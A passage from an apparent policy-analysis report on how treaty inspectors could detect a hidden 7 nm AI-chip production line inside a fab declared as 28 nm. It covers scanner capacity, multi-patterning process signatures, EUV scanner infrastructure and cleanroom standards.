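| plus 30,000 hidden, slower and with rework | 2,447,500 | 17.4 | 18 |

The small line needs one more scanner, or two if it has to work slowly. The large one needs 8 to 15 more, which would be hard to miss in a fab that otherwise needs three.

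The result for the small line doesn't depend much on the exposure counts. With Wennink's counts of 6 and 34, the fab would go from two scanners to three. Even if all 83 exposures in Jones's process used immersion, which no fab would choose, the hidden line would need only two more scanners.

Scanner productivity matters more. *Battling Fab Cycle Times* quotes an estimate from the University of California, Berkeley, that a fab starting 50,000 wafers a month needs about 50 scanners and steppers of all kinds. At 45 layers per wafer, each machine makes about 45,000 passes a month, less than a third of the rate in the example. At that rate, the declared product would need nine immersion scanners, and the hidden line would need three more.

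The Berkeley figure probably understates what a modern immersion scanner can do, because it averages over all the lithography machines. But a rough early-2023 estimate from SemiAnalysis also implies lower output than the example assumes. It held that SMIC could rearrange its hundred-odd DUV machines to make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, or roughly 1,000 per machine. At that rate, a line making 3,000 wafers a month would occupy about three machines, including those for the coarser layers.

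The hidden line adds about 26% to the fab's immersion work in the basic case and 51% in the slower one. These percentages don't depend on productivity, so an inspector could use them for a fab of any speed. In a fab with three scanners, though, 26% amounts to only one extra scanner.

### What 3,000 wafers a month would produce

Turning wafers into AI chips requires a die size and a yield. A die is one copy of the chip, cut from the wafer. ASML gives the largest area that its immersion scanners can print in one exposure as 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², which sets a practical limit on the size of a single die. A common formula for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

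Dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of a die. The second term allows for the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 dies of the maximum size, or about 90 dies of 600 mm², a size chosen here for comparison.

The yield is even less certain. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process. The 7 nm process is easier, so 20% serves as a pessimistic figure and 50% as an assumed better one. At 36,000 hidden wafers a year, the line would produce:

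| Die size | Working dies a year at 20% yield | Working dies a year at 50% yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 858 mm² | about 430,000 | about 1.1 million |
| 600 mm² | about 650,000 | about 1.6 million |

The American Enterprise Institute puts the 2026 target of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, at 1.6 million logic dies. A hidden line that needed only one or two extra scanners could therefore make between a quarter and all of that target in a year. In the worst of the four cases, matching the target would take about 11,000 wafers a month and, with the basic assumptions, three extra scanners. A line of 30,000 wafers a month would make 4 million to 16 million dies a year.

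These dies would still need memory and advanced packaging, either on site or elsewhere, to become AI accelerators. The American Enterprise Institute lists the two as separate bottlenecks in China's AI chip production. An inspector who missed the dies in the fab might still find them at the packaging plant, or notice high-bandwidth memory going to a customer with no declared use for it.

### Whether spare capacity could cover the difference

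A fab that bought exactly three scanners for 2.8 scanners' worth of work would run them near full capacity. Michael Lercel, an ASML product marketing director quoted in *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, explains that wafers spend longer in queues as utilisation rises. According to the article, waiting is the largest part of a wafer's time in the fab. A manager who wants to deliver chips quickly therefore has a good commercial reason to own a fourth scanner.

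In the example, the declared product would use 71% of the realistic capacity of four scanners, and adding the hidden line would raise this to 90%. Counting scanners could therefore fail to distinguish a cheating fab from an honest one. In the slower case, the work would exceed the capacity of four scanners by about 8%, so the fab would need a fifth, which the owner could explain as room for growth.

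Spare capacity cannot explain the extra scanners for the larger line. A fab with 11 scanners making 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm would be using only about a quarter of their capacity. Scanners are far too expensive to leave idle that much. The American Enterprise Institute estimates $5–7 billion for about 90 immersion machines, which works out at roughly $55–78 million each. An inspector would be right to suspect a second product, although the extra scanners might be for a legitimate expansion that had not yet started production.

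The declared process also makes the count uncertain. The hidden line's 105,000 passes equal only 2.6 exposures for each of the 40,000 declared wafers. A 28 nm process with 13 immersion exposures instead of 10 would therefore produce a slightly larger surplus than the hidden line, without any violation. Published totals for 28 nm range from 40 to 50 masks, and a fab may print some moderately fine layers on immersion machines because they are idle. An inspector who doesn't know which machine prints each layer could easily mistake a legitimate process for a hidden line, or the reverse.

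The owner might also add no scanners and make fewer declared wafers instead. In the three-scanner example, 3,000 hidden wafers would displace about 8,300 wafers at 28 nm, roughly a fifth of the declared output. The scanner count would be normal, but shipments of finished 28 nm wafers would fall short of the declaration. Inspectors could find the gap by comparing sales with declared output, if they trusted the sales records or could check them with customers.

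Hidden wafers would make up a larger share of the wafers in progress than of the starts because their process takes longer. *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives about 40 days for a 28 nm wafer and 80 to 85 for a 7 nm one. In a steady process, the number of wafers in progress equals the start rate multiplied by the cycle time. The declared product would have about 53,000 wafers in progress, and the hidden line 8,000 to 8,500. Inspectors who counted the wafers would find about 15% more than the declared product required, although the hidden line added only 7.5% to the starts. Slow production could cause a similar excess, so inspectors would have to check which process route some of those wafers were following.

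Scanners are only part of the equipment a hidden line needs. The Gartner analyst estimated in 2016 that a 7 nm line needs $160 million of equipment for every 1,000 wafers a month, or $480 million for the hidden line if it shared no equipment with the rest of the fab. One or two scanners would account for perhaps $55–155 million of that. Most of the rest would go on other process and measurement tools, but the fab would need to buy fewer of these if its existing tools had spare capacity.

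To settle the question for a particular fab, inspectors would need its list of immersion layers for each declared product and the number of wafers each scanner exposed per day over several months. They would also need the rework rate, the running speeds and the time each machine spent idle or under repair, because these determine how much of the apparent slack is real. Four scanners could make either 400,000 or 505,000 passes in a month, so inspectors would need these records and an independent count of wafers started and finished to tell which had happened.

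## Etching, deposition and measurement: the extra process steps

A hidden 7 nm line might need only one or two extra scanners, but it would etch, coat and measure each wafer far more often than a 28 nm line does. Most of the extra work comes from multi-patterning and building the fins. Most of it uses types of equipment that a 28 nm fab already has, so inspectors who looked for unusual machines instead of counting scanners would miss most of this work.

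### Turning one printed line into four

Self-aligned patterning uses a temporary line, called a mandrel, as a scaffold for finer lines. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, studied a test wafer on which this method had reduced the pitch from 128 nm to 32 nm. The sequence was:

1. Lithography and etching produced mandrels at a 128 nm pitch.
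2. Atomic layer deposition (ALD), which builds up a very thin, even film, coated the tops and sides of the mandrels and the gaps between them.
3. An etch that works straight down removed the film from the tops and gaps but left it on the sides.
4. A chemically selective etch removed the mandrels. The strips of film from their sides, called spacers, remained as lines at a 64 nm pitch.
5. The same coating and etching, repeated on these lines, produced lines at a 32 nm pitch.

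Stopping after step 4 gives self-aligned double patterning, and continuing to step 5 gives self-aligned quadruple patterning. A circuit also needs breaks in its lines, so the fab usually uses another mask to mark the cuts. Abercrombie, of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, counts two masks for a metal layer made with double patterning, one for the mandrels and one that blocks parts of the pattern.

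The main alternative to the spacer method is to expose and etch the wafer twice, placing the second set of lines between the first. According to SemiWiki, the spacer method replaces the second round of coating, baking, exposing and developing with deposition and etching. Both methods may take two exposures once the fab adds a cut mask, but with spacers, line spacing depends on the thickness of a film rather than on how accurately the two exposures are aligned.

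The table gives the number of main steps before any cuts. The Tokyo Electron process comes from Semiconductor Digest, and the fin process from SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density*. The counts are approximate because the processes start and finish at different films.

| Method | Exposures | Spacer coatings | Etches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plain exposure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
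| Two full cycles | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-aligned double patterning | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Quadruple patterning, Tokyo Electron | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Quadruple patterning for fins, SPIE | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Quadruple patterning therefore adds two depositions and five or six etches to a plain exposure. The SPIE process also includes a wet clean between the two rounds. This count leaves out much of the routine work. According to SemiAnalysis, one full lithography cycle can take dozens of steps, including bakes, cleans and inspections.

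Multiple patterning also requires more measurement, because early errors carry through to the final pattern. If the mandrels are 1 nm too wide, the gaps between them are 1 nm too narrow, and neighbouring spaces in the finished pattern differ by 2 nm. This error, called pitch walk, matters especially for fins because, as Pflüger and colleagues explain, small differences in spacing can cause large differences in etch depth.

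The SPIE process kept the average pitch walk to 0.5 nm. Its developers checked the roughness of the lines after lithography, after quadruple patterning and after etching the fins. The first check alone used 131 electron-microscope images from one wafer. They also used scatterometry, which infers the shape of lines from reflected light, to adjust later steps. A plain exposure might need only one check of line width and one of overlay.

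### What fins add to a 28 nm process

Besides multi-patterning, a FinFET process needs changes to the transistors themselves. Chipworks (2015) and Siliconics examined chips from Intel's 14 nm process, which show what FinFETs require:

- Intel etched fins at a pitch of about 42 nm, then used several more steps to shape them. It also doped the base of each fin from a solid film, to reduce leakage underneath.
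- At the source and drain, where current enters and leaves the transistor, Intel etched cavities and filled them by epitaxy, which grows new crystal on the existing silicon. It did this for both types of transistor on the chip.
- The gate contained several thin metal films, which had to cover the sides of the fins as well as the top. The films differed between the two transistor types.
- Intel etched back the tops of the gates and filled the space with an insulator. A contact that landed slightly out of place would then not short-circuit to the gate.

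These changes also require more polishing to flatten the wafer between steps. EEJournal (2014) reported seven to nine polishing steps for a FinFET's transistors and local connections, and about 20 for the whole chip.

Many 28 nm fabs already do some of this work. The textbook *Introduction to Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology* lists ALD, selective epitaxy, double patterning and high-k metal gates as widely used by the 32 nm node. High-k metal gates combine a metal gate with an insulator that leaks less than the older material. Because double patterning was already in use at 32 nm, an inspector can't treat every trace of it as proof of a FinFET line.

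The overlap depends on which 28 nm process the fab runs. In a PC Watch chart of foundry processes, most versions of TSMC's 28 nm process have high-k metal gates, but one low-power version uses the older silicon oxynitride insulator. A fab that runs only that low-power version would have less reason to own tools for depositing gate metals. An inspector could not tell from a declaration of "28 nm" which kind of fab to expect.

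*The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing* (Rolin, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much of this equipment a 28 nm fab uses. Rolin works at imec, a Belgian research centre that models fabs tool by tool to estimate their emissions. In its 28 nm model, dry etching causes 21% of the carbon footprint, chemical vapour deposition 15%, metal deposition about 10%, epitaxy 10% and lithography only 9%. Emissions are a poor guide to the number of machines, but the model does include epitaxy, so finding an epitaxy tool in a 28 nm fab would not be suspicious.

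### Multi-patterning in SMIC's N+3 process

Huawei's recent Kirin 9030 phone processor shows how these steps combine in production without EUV. SMIC makes the chip on N+3, its third-generation 7 nm process. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut thin slices through the chip, photographed them with an electron microscope and worked out the patterning from the spacing of the lines.

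Metal layers are numbered upwards from the transistors, starting at M0. The table gives the pitches that Ahmad and Wagner measured. The patterning listed for the fins and M0 to M2 is their interpretation. For the other layers, it follows from the single-exposure limit of an immersion scanner, a pitch of about 76 nm.

| Layer in N+3 | Pitch | Patterning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fins | about 32 nm | quadruple |
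| M0 | 32.5 nm | quadruple |
| M1 | 38 nm | double |
| M2 | 40 nm | double |
| M3 | 44 nm | more than one exposure, or spacers |
| Gates | 57 nm | more than one exposure, or spacers |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | one exposure is enough |
| M7 to M11 | 128–148 nm | one exposure is enough |
| M12 and M13 | 1,920 and 4,600 nm | one exposure is enough |

The fins were the hardest to interpret. Their spacing in the processor cores could also have come from an unusual arrangement of mandrels at two different pitches, but the pattern in the memory cells made it more likely that a single 128 nm mandrel pitch was divided by four to give the 32 nm grid. Pflüger and colleagues measured a test wafer with the same reduction.

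For comparison, Ahmad and Wagner examined a chip made on TSMC's N6, a process of similar density. Its finest metal layers have a pitch of around 40 nm and need only double patterning. SMIC's tighter M0 therefore requires an extra round of spacers, more masks and stricter overlay control. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* likewise reports that making chips without EUV requires additional masking and etching.

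The lower half of the table may matter more to a verifier. Ten of the 14 metal layers have pitches that an immersion scanner can print in one exposure, and some are coarse enough for older machines. A 28 nm fab's ordinary tools could therefore make most of the wiring in an advanced chip. The unusual work is mostly in the fins, the gates and the lowest four metal layers.

That would change at finer nodes. Ahmad and Wagner expect a successor to N+3 to reduce M2 to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple patterning, and M1 might need it too. Each change would add more etching and deposition for every hidden wafer.

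### Tools that both lines could use

A 7 nm line would need very little equipment that a 28 nm line would not.

| Group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Shared unchanged | Resist coaters, dry scanners, wet-cleaning benches, polishers, ion implanters |
| Shared platform, different chambers or recipes | Plasma etchers, ALD, epitaxy and metal deposition tools, overlay and line-width measurement |
| Distinctive of advanced nodes | EUV scanners, isotropic etch chambers for gate-all-around transistors |

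Many etching and deposition tools consist of a common platform with several process chambers attached. Two machines can look the same from the aisle and share a platform name but have chambers that do different jobs. An inspector would therefore need a list of chambers, gases and recipes, not just platforms.

An isotropic etch chamber etches in every direction, so it can remove material from underneath a structure. Patel and colleagues call one such chamber, made by the US company Lam Research, essential for the latest 2 nm gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side. The operator of a declared 28 nm fab would struggle to explain why it had one. But a 7 nm line makes FinFETs instead, so the absence of such a chamber would not rule out hidden 7 nm production.

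Trade records might miss the chamber too. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Lam could not export the chamber to China from its US factories, but could legally sell it there from its factory in Malaysia if no US persons took part. A verifier who relied on American export records would not see such a sale. Records from all of a toolmaker's factories would show it, if they identified the chamber.

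The 2023 US export rules covered tools for epitaxy, metal deposition and ALD, among others. These tools belong to the middle group, where the general type is common but some versions suit advanced nodes better. An inspector could ask what each version can do and compare that with the declared process. But a fab might buy newer tools than it needs for ordinary reasons, such as better reliability or plans for a later product.

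Rolin's 2025 presentation puts a high-volume fab at several hundred tools and shows that newer nodes need more steps, tools and cleanroom space for the same output. The comparison assumes 60,000 wafers a month, with tools in use 70% of the time. The other 30% is spare time, which matters a lot for a small hidden line.

### How much work 3,000 wafers would add

Take again the fab that declares 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and secretly makes 3,000 at 7 nm. In Rolin's model, the carbon footprint per mask layer stays fairly stable from node to node, so the number of mask layers gives a rough measure of total work. With 45 masks at 28 nm and 83 at 7 nm, the monthly totals are:

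Declared: 40,000 × 45 = 1,800,000 mask layers

Hidden: 3,000 × 83 = 249,000 mask layers

The hidden line therefore increases the fab's work by about 14%. If its tools were busy 70% of the time before, they would now be busy about 80% of the time, so the fab might not need to buy many more of these shared tools. A hidden line of 30,000 wafers would increase the work by about 138%, which the existing tools could not absorb.

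An inspector might expect multi-patterning to require more etching tools per scanner. We can test this by assuming one etch per mask, plus the extra etches for spacers. N+3 has two quadruple-patterned layers, which add five etches each by Tokyo Electron's count. If its gates and M3 also use spacers, it has four double-patterned layers, which add two each. That makes 18 extra etches, for a total of 101 per hidden wafer. The immersion exposures are the same as in the earlier scanner example, 10 at 28 nm and 35 at 7 nm.

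| Monthly production | Etches | Immersion exposures | Etches per immersion exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 declared | 1,800,000 | 400,000 | 4.5 |
| 3,000 hidden | 303,000 | 105,000 | 2.9 |
| Both together | 2,103,000 | 505,000 | 4.2 |

The ratio falls because hidden wafers exceed declared ones by a larger factor in immersion exposures than in etches. The change is also too small to be useful. A legitimate 28 nm process with 13 immersion layers instead of 10 would have a ratio of about 3.5, lower than that of the fab with the hidden line. Assuming one etch per mask is crude, since masks for ion implantation need none, but a more exact count would face the same variation between processes.

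ALD is more promising because 28 nm production uses less of it. Under the same assumptions, each hidden wafer needs eight spacer coatings, or 24,000 a month in total. If the declared process used ALD for three films on each wafer, the spacers would increase ALD work by 20%. In a fab running only the older silicon oxynitride process, they might account for most of the ALD work.

Purchases of precursors, the chemicals that supply the material for these films, could reveal the same increase. An inspector would learn less from the names of the chemicals. The SPIE process made its spacers from silicon dioxide and etched them with fluorine-based gases, which are common in chipmaking. Tokyo Electron's process also used titanium dioxide spacers, which would be a more unusual purchase for a 28 nm fab. But Rolin (2022), in *The Environmental Footprint of Si Chip Manufacturing*, counts 70 special gases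 and 50 chemicals among a fab's inputs, so an inspector would have to know which ones to look for.

### Measurement tools and time in the fab

A 28 nm fab already has tools to measure overlay and line widths and to find defects. A hidden line would use them more, with tighter limits and more measurement points on each wafer. It would probably also rely more on electron-beam inspection, which finds smaller defects than optical inspection but is slower. It could still need few extra machines, especially if the owner accepted a low yield and inspected fewer wafers.

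The tools' measurements are more revealing. A 28 nm process that prints every layer in one exposure has no pitch walk, so its engineers have no reason to measure it. Finding a routine measurement of pitch walk at a 32 nm pitch would be strong evidence that the fab was using spacers on something much finer than 28 nm. The measurement program would stay on the tool even when no hidden wafer was there, unless someone deleted it. Comparing the stored programs with the tool's usage log could show that some were missing.

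Hidden wafers would also stay in the fab about six weeks longer than declared ones. A 28 nm wafer takes 40 days and a 7 nm wafer takes 80 to 85, roughly one day per mask layer in both cases, which suggests the time depends mainly on the number of layers. An inspector could mark a batch at the start and check whether it left on time, but a delay alone would prove little, since batches are also delayed by broken machines, late orders or engineering tests.

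The owner could also hide the difference by giving the advanced wafers priority, so that they rarely had to queue. The wafers would still make the same number of visits to the machines, so counting visits would be more reliable than counting weeks, although it would require access to records for each batch.

### What a varied product mix could explain

One argument that these signs would expose a hidden line is that some of them should not appear in an ordinary 28 nm fab at all. A recipe for etching fins, or a program for measuring pitch walk at 32 nm, is suspicious even if the fab runs it on only a few wafers. Fins also form early in the process, so a hidden wafer would have them for most of its time in the fab. Unlike a surplus of etching tools, this evidence does not weaken as the hidden line gets smaller.

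Spacer patterning also has uses outside advanced logic, and a real fab may make several products. Chen's *Self-Aligned Spacer Patterning for Minimum Pitch Metal in DRAM* describes a process similar to quadruple patterning for memory-chip wiring down to a pitch of about 37 nm. According to Semiconductor Digest, makers of tiny mechanical devices, such as motion sensors, have used comparable sequences of deposition and etching for decades, though at much larger sizes. Planar logic can also use fine patterning. In Rolin's 2022 table of process nodes, the 20 nm generation has flat transistors but the same 64 nm metal pitch as the 14 nm generation.

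Development work could explain other oddities. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often install a domestic tool next to a Western one and run the same experiments on both, to help the domestic toolmaker catch up. Such a fab would have surplus etching and deposition tools even if it had no hidden production. It might also have batches that take unusually long or follow routes that match no commercial product.

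These explanations account for totals, such as the number of etching tools or the average time in process, more convincingly than for specific recipes. A motion sensor has no use for fins at a 32 nm pitch, and a fab that makes memory can declare that it does. An agreement could require owners to list every product and development project that uses spacers, with its finest pitch, so that inspectors could compare the list with the recipes. Without such a list, an owner could call any unexpected recipe an experiment, and inspectors would have to find out how many wafers had used it.

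These signs would also be weaker if the hidden line had an EUV scanner. As imec explains, a single EUV exposure replaces many of the steps in quadruple patterning, including much of the etching and deposition. The owner could then avoid some of the unusual recipes, but would have to hide the scanner.

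## Whether an EUV scanner could go unnoticed

An EUV scanner has no use in a 28 nm process, so even one would contradict the declaration, even if it printed only a few wafers a day. The owner would have to hide it, which would be hard because of how the machine makes its light.

### How an EUV scanner makes light

An immersion scanner gets its light from an electrical discharge in a mixture of gases, but making EUV light is much more complicated. A generator melts tin and fires out 50,000 droplets a second, each about 25 micrometres across, according to Stockman's *EUV lithography adds to increasing hydrogen demand at leading-edge fabs*, an article from the gas supplier Linde. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. As Intel explains, a weak pulse flattens the droplet into a pancake, then a stronger one turns it into plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that gives off light at 13.5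 nm.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner has to guide it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) puts the loss at more than 30% per reflection, so ten reflections would leave less than 3% of the light. The source therefore has to produce far more light than the wafer receives, and the building has to carry away the heat.

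The tin would also coat the mirrors if nothing stopped it. Hydrogen flowing through the source reacts with stray tin to form a gas, which pumps remove. Hydrogen suits the job because it absorbs little EUV light and carries heat well. The machine uses about 600 litres of it a minute, measured at standard pressure, according to *Hydrogen Recovery in EUV Lithography* (2023) by Bailey, who works for the vacuum-pump maker Edwards.

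### What the building has to supply

Intel installed its first European EUV scanner in 2022 at Fab 34 in Leixlip, Ireland, where the equipment spans four levels. Vacuum pumps and the cabinets that power the laser are in the basement. The 25 kW laser is in the subfab, the level directly below the cleanroom, and its beam travels up through the cleanroom floor to the scanner. A built-in crane for assembling the machine extends into the ceiling above. The equipment has about 700 connections to electrical, mechanical, chemical and gas supplies, according to Engineers Ireland, which published Intel's account of the delivery.

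| | EUV scanner | Immersion scanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light source | Laser striking molten tin | Electrical discharge in gas |
| Path of the light | Mirrors in a vacuum | Lenses, then water above the wafer |
| Mask | Reflects the light | Lets the light through |
| Electric power | about 1.3 MW with support equipment | about 0.17 MW (estimate from about 2008) |
| Hydrogen | about 600 litres a minute | none for the light source |
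| Ceiling | 10 feet (3 m) above standard at Fab 34 | standard |
| Weight | 150–180 tonnes, newest models | – |
| Price | $150–400 million | about $55–78 million |

The lower weight comes from an ASML spokesperson quoted on SemiWiki, who was describing the first High-NA system, a new generation of EUV scanner with a larger numerical aperture. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) gives the higher weight for ASML's most advanced systems. The part of Intel's machine that stands in the cleanroom is about the size of a school bus, but the machine needs much more space than that. ASML engineers found that the support facilities for lithography systems took up as much room as the production lines, according to ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024).

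The 1.3 MW figure comes from the same article and is an estimate ASML made about seven years earlier. Much of that power went into cooling the system and handling the hydrogen. The total seems not to have changed much since. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives 5.5 kWh per wafer pass for its NXE:3800E scanner in 2025, or 1.1 MW at an assumed 200 wafers an hour.

These demands are specific to ASML's design, and a different design could reduce them. The 2024 paper on energy efficiency proposes a scanner with far fewer mirrors. It would need a tenth of the laser power, and making its light would take about 80 kW of electricity, compared with roughly 1 MW today. Nobody has built such a scanner, but it would go undetected under treaty rules that relied on power use alone.

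### Making room for the machine

Intel spent 18 months on design and construction to get Fab 34 ready for the scanner, even though the fab was new. The builders had to raise the ceiling for the cranes and plan the building around the machine's dimensions.

Altering a working 28 nm fab would be harder. The owner would need extra height above the cleanroom, openings for the beam and pipes, and a floor that could take the weight. The construction would be close to machines that tolerate very little dust or vibration. Part of the fab would probably have to stop production for months, and the declared output would fall.

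An owner who planned ahead could avoid retrofitting a fab for an EUV scanner by building a new "28 nm" fab with a tall bay, strong floors and spare utility connections. The empty bay would not prove that the owner intended to cheat, since they might hope to upgrade openly one day. An agreement could require owners to declare such bays and let inspectors check that they stay empty. The owner could also put the scanner in a neighbouring building and move wafers across a bridge, so inspectors would need access to every building connected to the declared fab.

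### Who would notice it

Someone who knew lithography and could walk the whole cleanroom would almost certainly recognise an EUV scanner. The owner could keep visitors out of the scanner's bay, perhaps by calling it a development area or claiming trade secrecy. Inspectors could then compare the rooms they had seen with the building's floor plan.

The subfab would be harder to disguise because an EUV scanner needs so much equipment there. A 28 nm fab also has lasers, pumps and gas cabinets, but no carbon dioxide laser with a beam line running up to a scanner. Immersion scanners work at atmospheric pressure, so large vacuum pumps below the lithography area would also be out of place. Singer, in *EUV*, quotes an Edwards manager saying that other tools repeatedly load, process and clean, whereas the EUV tool runs continuously. Its pumps would run continuously too. The scanner also needs equipment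 to treat its exhaust hydrogen, and Edwards describes systems that either burn the gas or dilute it until it is safe to release.

A utility engineer who saw only the fab's total electricity use would probably not notice an EUV scanner. If each wafer took 800 kWh to make, a fab starting 40,000 wafers a month would draw an average of about 44 MW, and one scanner would add 3%. Even in fabs that use EUV openly, the scanners use only about 11% of the electricity, according to TechInsights' *EUV Lithography*. An engineer with the internal wiring plans would be more likely to notice the scanner, because the lithography area of a 28 nm fab has no other steady load of more than a megawatt.

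Hydrogen deliveries could reveal more. The scanner uses 600 litres a minute, or 36 cubic metres an hour. Stockman wrote around 2018 that the most advanced fabs used several cubic metres per wafer. If a 28 nm wafer takes one to three cubic metres, a fab starting 40,000 wafers a month uses 55 to 165 cubic metres an hour, and the scanner would increase that by 22% to 65%. The scanner would empty one of the large 10,000-cubic-metre gas trailers Stockman describes about every 12 days.

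However, Edwards sells a system that recovers 70–80% of the hydrogen. At 80%, the increase would fall to between 4% and 13%, and the extra trailer would come only once every two months. Epitaxy, etching and several other steps also use hydrogen, so a busy fab could explain a rise of that size. The recovery system would then be the better clue, because Edwards developed it for EUV tools and a 28 nm fab would have little reason to buy one.

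A satellite can't photograph an EUV scanner inside a fab. It might photograph the building work, or the delivery if it passed overhead at the right time. An EUV scanner shipped to Intel filled four cargo planes and more than 35 trucks, but a fab under construction receives many other heavy loads, so the delivery might not stand out.

Even without finding the scanner, an inspector could look for its masks. Because glass absorbs EUV light, an EUV mask has to be a patterned mirror, which an inspector could tell apart from an ordinary transparent mask. It also needs special care because a particle on its front surface spoils the same spot in every exposure. In slides published by EUV Litho, which runs workshops on the technology, ASML set a target of less than one added particle per 10,000 wafer exposures. It listed two ways to reach that target, a cleaner scanner and a pellicle, which is a thin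 membrane that keeps particles off the pattern. The pellicle has to let EUV light through and survive the heat. In slides from EUV Litho (2017), ASML confirmed its own pellicle design for a source power of at least 140 W.

A fab using such masks would need to inspect them regularly for particles, and the results would stay in its records. The masks are small enough to carry out of the building before a visit, so inspectors would do better to examine the mask store without notice and compare its contents with the fab's mask orders.

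### Where a hidden scanner could come from

ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres note that the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer there. Elsewhere, it sells a few dozen a year to a handful of chipmakers. Notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It therefore suggest monitoring EUV scanners as one of the key inputs to AI chip production.

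Delivery records alone would not be enough to track EUV scanners, because owners can move them. Intel's first scanner in Ireland came from its development fab in Oregon. A country that already has EUV fabs could transfer an older scanner to a site declared as 28 nm. But it would struggle to hide the move from ASML. More than 100 ASML staff helped install the machine in Ireland, and installing the first High-NA system took 250 engineers six months.

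China could avoid depending on ASML only by building its own machine. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team had built one many times larger, which filled nearly a whole factory floor. Reuters' sources blamed the machine's shortcomings mainly on difficulty obtaining sufficiently precise optics. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

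Later reports do not show the prototype getting much closer to production. In the summer of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the prototype had still not exposed a wafer. A group in Harbin had reached about 100 W of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 W from ASML's production sources. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) also described the prototype as years from production. According to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), senior Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October that China was developing EUV equipment and said that its chipmakers were still using DUV.

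That same month, the start-up Landau Flint showed a prototype light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that the company's staff expected series production to take another three to five years. The company lists a smaller source with an output above 15 W and a continuous running time of over 100 hours. Commercial scanners need hundreds of watts and much longer running times.

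But a hidden line could use a weaker light source than a commercial fab. Jones's model of a 7 nm process with EUV includes five EUV exposures per wafer, so 3,000 hidden wafers a month would need 15,000 exposures, or about 21 an hour. If printing speed is proportional to power, and ASML's 600 W machine prints 200 wafers an hour, a 100 W machine would print about 33. It would need to run a little over 60% of the time. For a line this small, optics and reliability are probably bigger obstacles than power.

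The prototype also gives reason not to rely on a scanner's size to reveal it. It fills most of a factory floor, yet the public did not learn of it until months after its completion. Its engineers worked under false names, but people who knew the project still revealed it. However, inspectors had no right to enter that laboratory, whereas they might have the right to enter a declared fab.

### Whether a hidden line would need EUV

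An owner could avoid these risks by using multi-patterning instead of EUV, as SMIC did for the 7 nm chips it was selling in 2022. So even if inspectors searched every room and found no EUV scanner, they could not rule out a hidden 7 nm line.

A small line would not save much lithography equipment by using EUV. In Jones's model, EUV replaces 15 immersion exposures per wafer. At 3,000 wafers a month, that is 45,000 passes a month, about a third of one immersion scanner's capacity in the earlier example. That saving alone would not justify spending at least $150 million on a conspicuous machine. EUV would also reduce etching and deposition and might improve yield, but a government that mainly wanted secrecy could do without it and accept higher costs.

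EUV offers a greater advantage at finer nodes, where more layers would need quadruple patterning without it. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process, which does not use EUV, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent. A state might accept the extra cost for a few thousand wafers, but it would be harder to bear in a large programme competing with fabs that use EUV.

An agreement could ban EUV scanners from declared mature-node fabs. Honest owners would lose nothing, and inspectors could check compliance without learning the details of the declared process. The ban would not stop a 7 nm line, but it would make hidden production at finer nodes slower and more expensive.

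## What the building, the cleanroom and satellite images reveal

If a hidden line uses only immersion scanners, the fab may contain no machine that obviously doesn't belong there. An inspector examining the cleanroom would mostly learn how large the fab is, even though finer chips seem to need cleaner air. A government without access would mostly learn the same from satellite images. Knowing the fab's size helps detect a large hidden line but hardly helps detect a small one.

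### Cleanroom classes

A particle that lands on a wafer can ruin a chip, so fabs filter their air constantly. The international standard ISO 14644-1 grades cleanrooms from Class 1, the cleanest, to Class 9. ASHRAE's *Clean Spaces*, a handbook chapter from the US society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, gives the limit for each class as:

C = 10ᴺ × (0.1 / D)^2.08

*N* is the class, *D* is a particle diameter in micrometres, and *C* is the number of particles that size or larger that the standard allows per cubic metre of air. Each class therefore allows ten times as many particles as the one before.

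| ISO class | Particles of 0.1 µm or more per m³ | Particles of 0.5 µm or more per m³ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | – |
| 4 | 10,000 | 352 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,520 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 35,200 |
| 8 | – | 3,520,000 |

Even in a Class 5 room, a cubic metre of air can contain 100,000 particles wider than the finest wires on a 28 nm chip. Modern fabs therefore keep wafers out of the room's air, whichever node they make. The wafers travel in sealed pods and come out only inside the tools, in small enclosures called minienvironments that have their own filtered air. HORIBA's *Cleanroom Classification Chart (ISO Class 1 to 9)*, a page from an equipment supplier, recommends local Class 1 zones for lithography and pod handling inside a wider Class 5 or 6 room.

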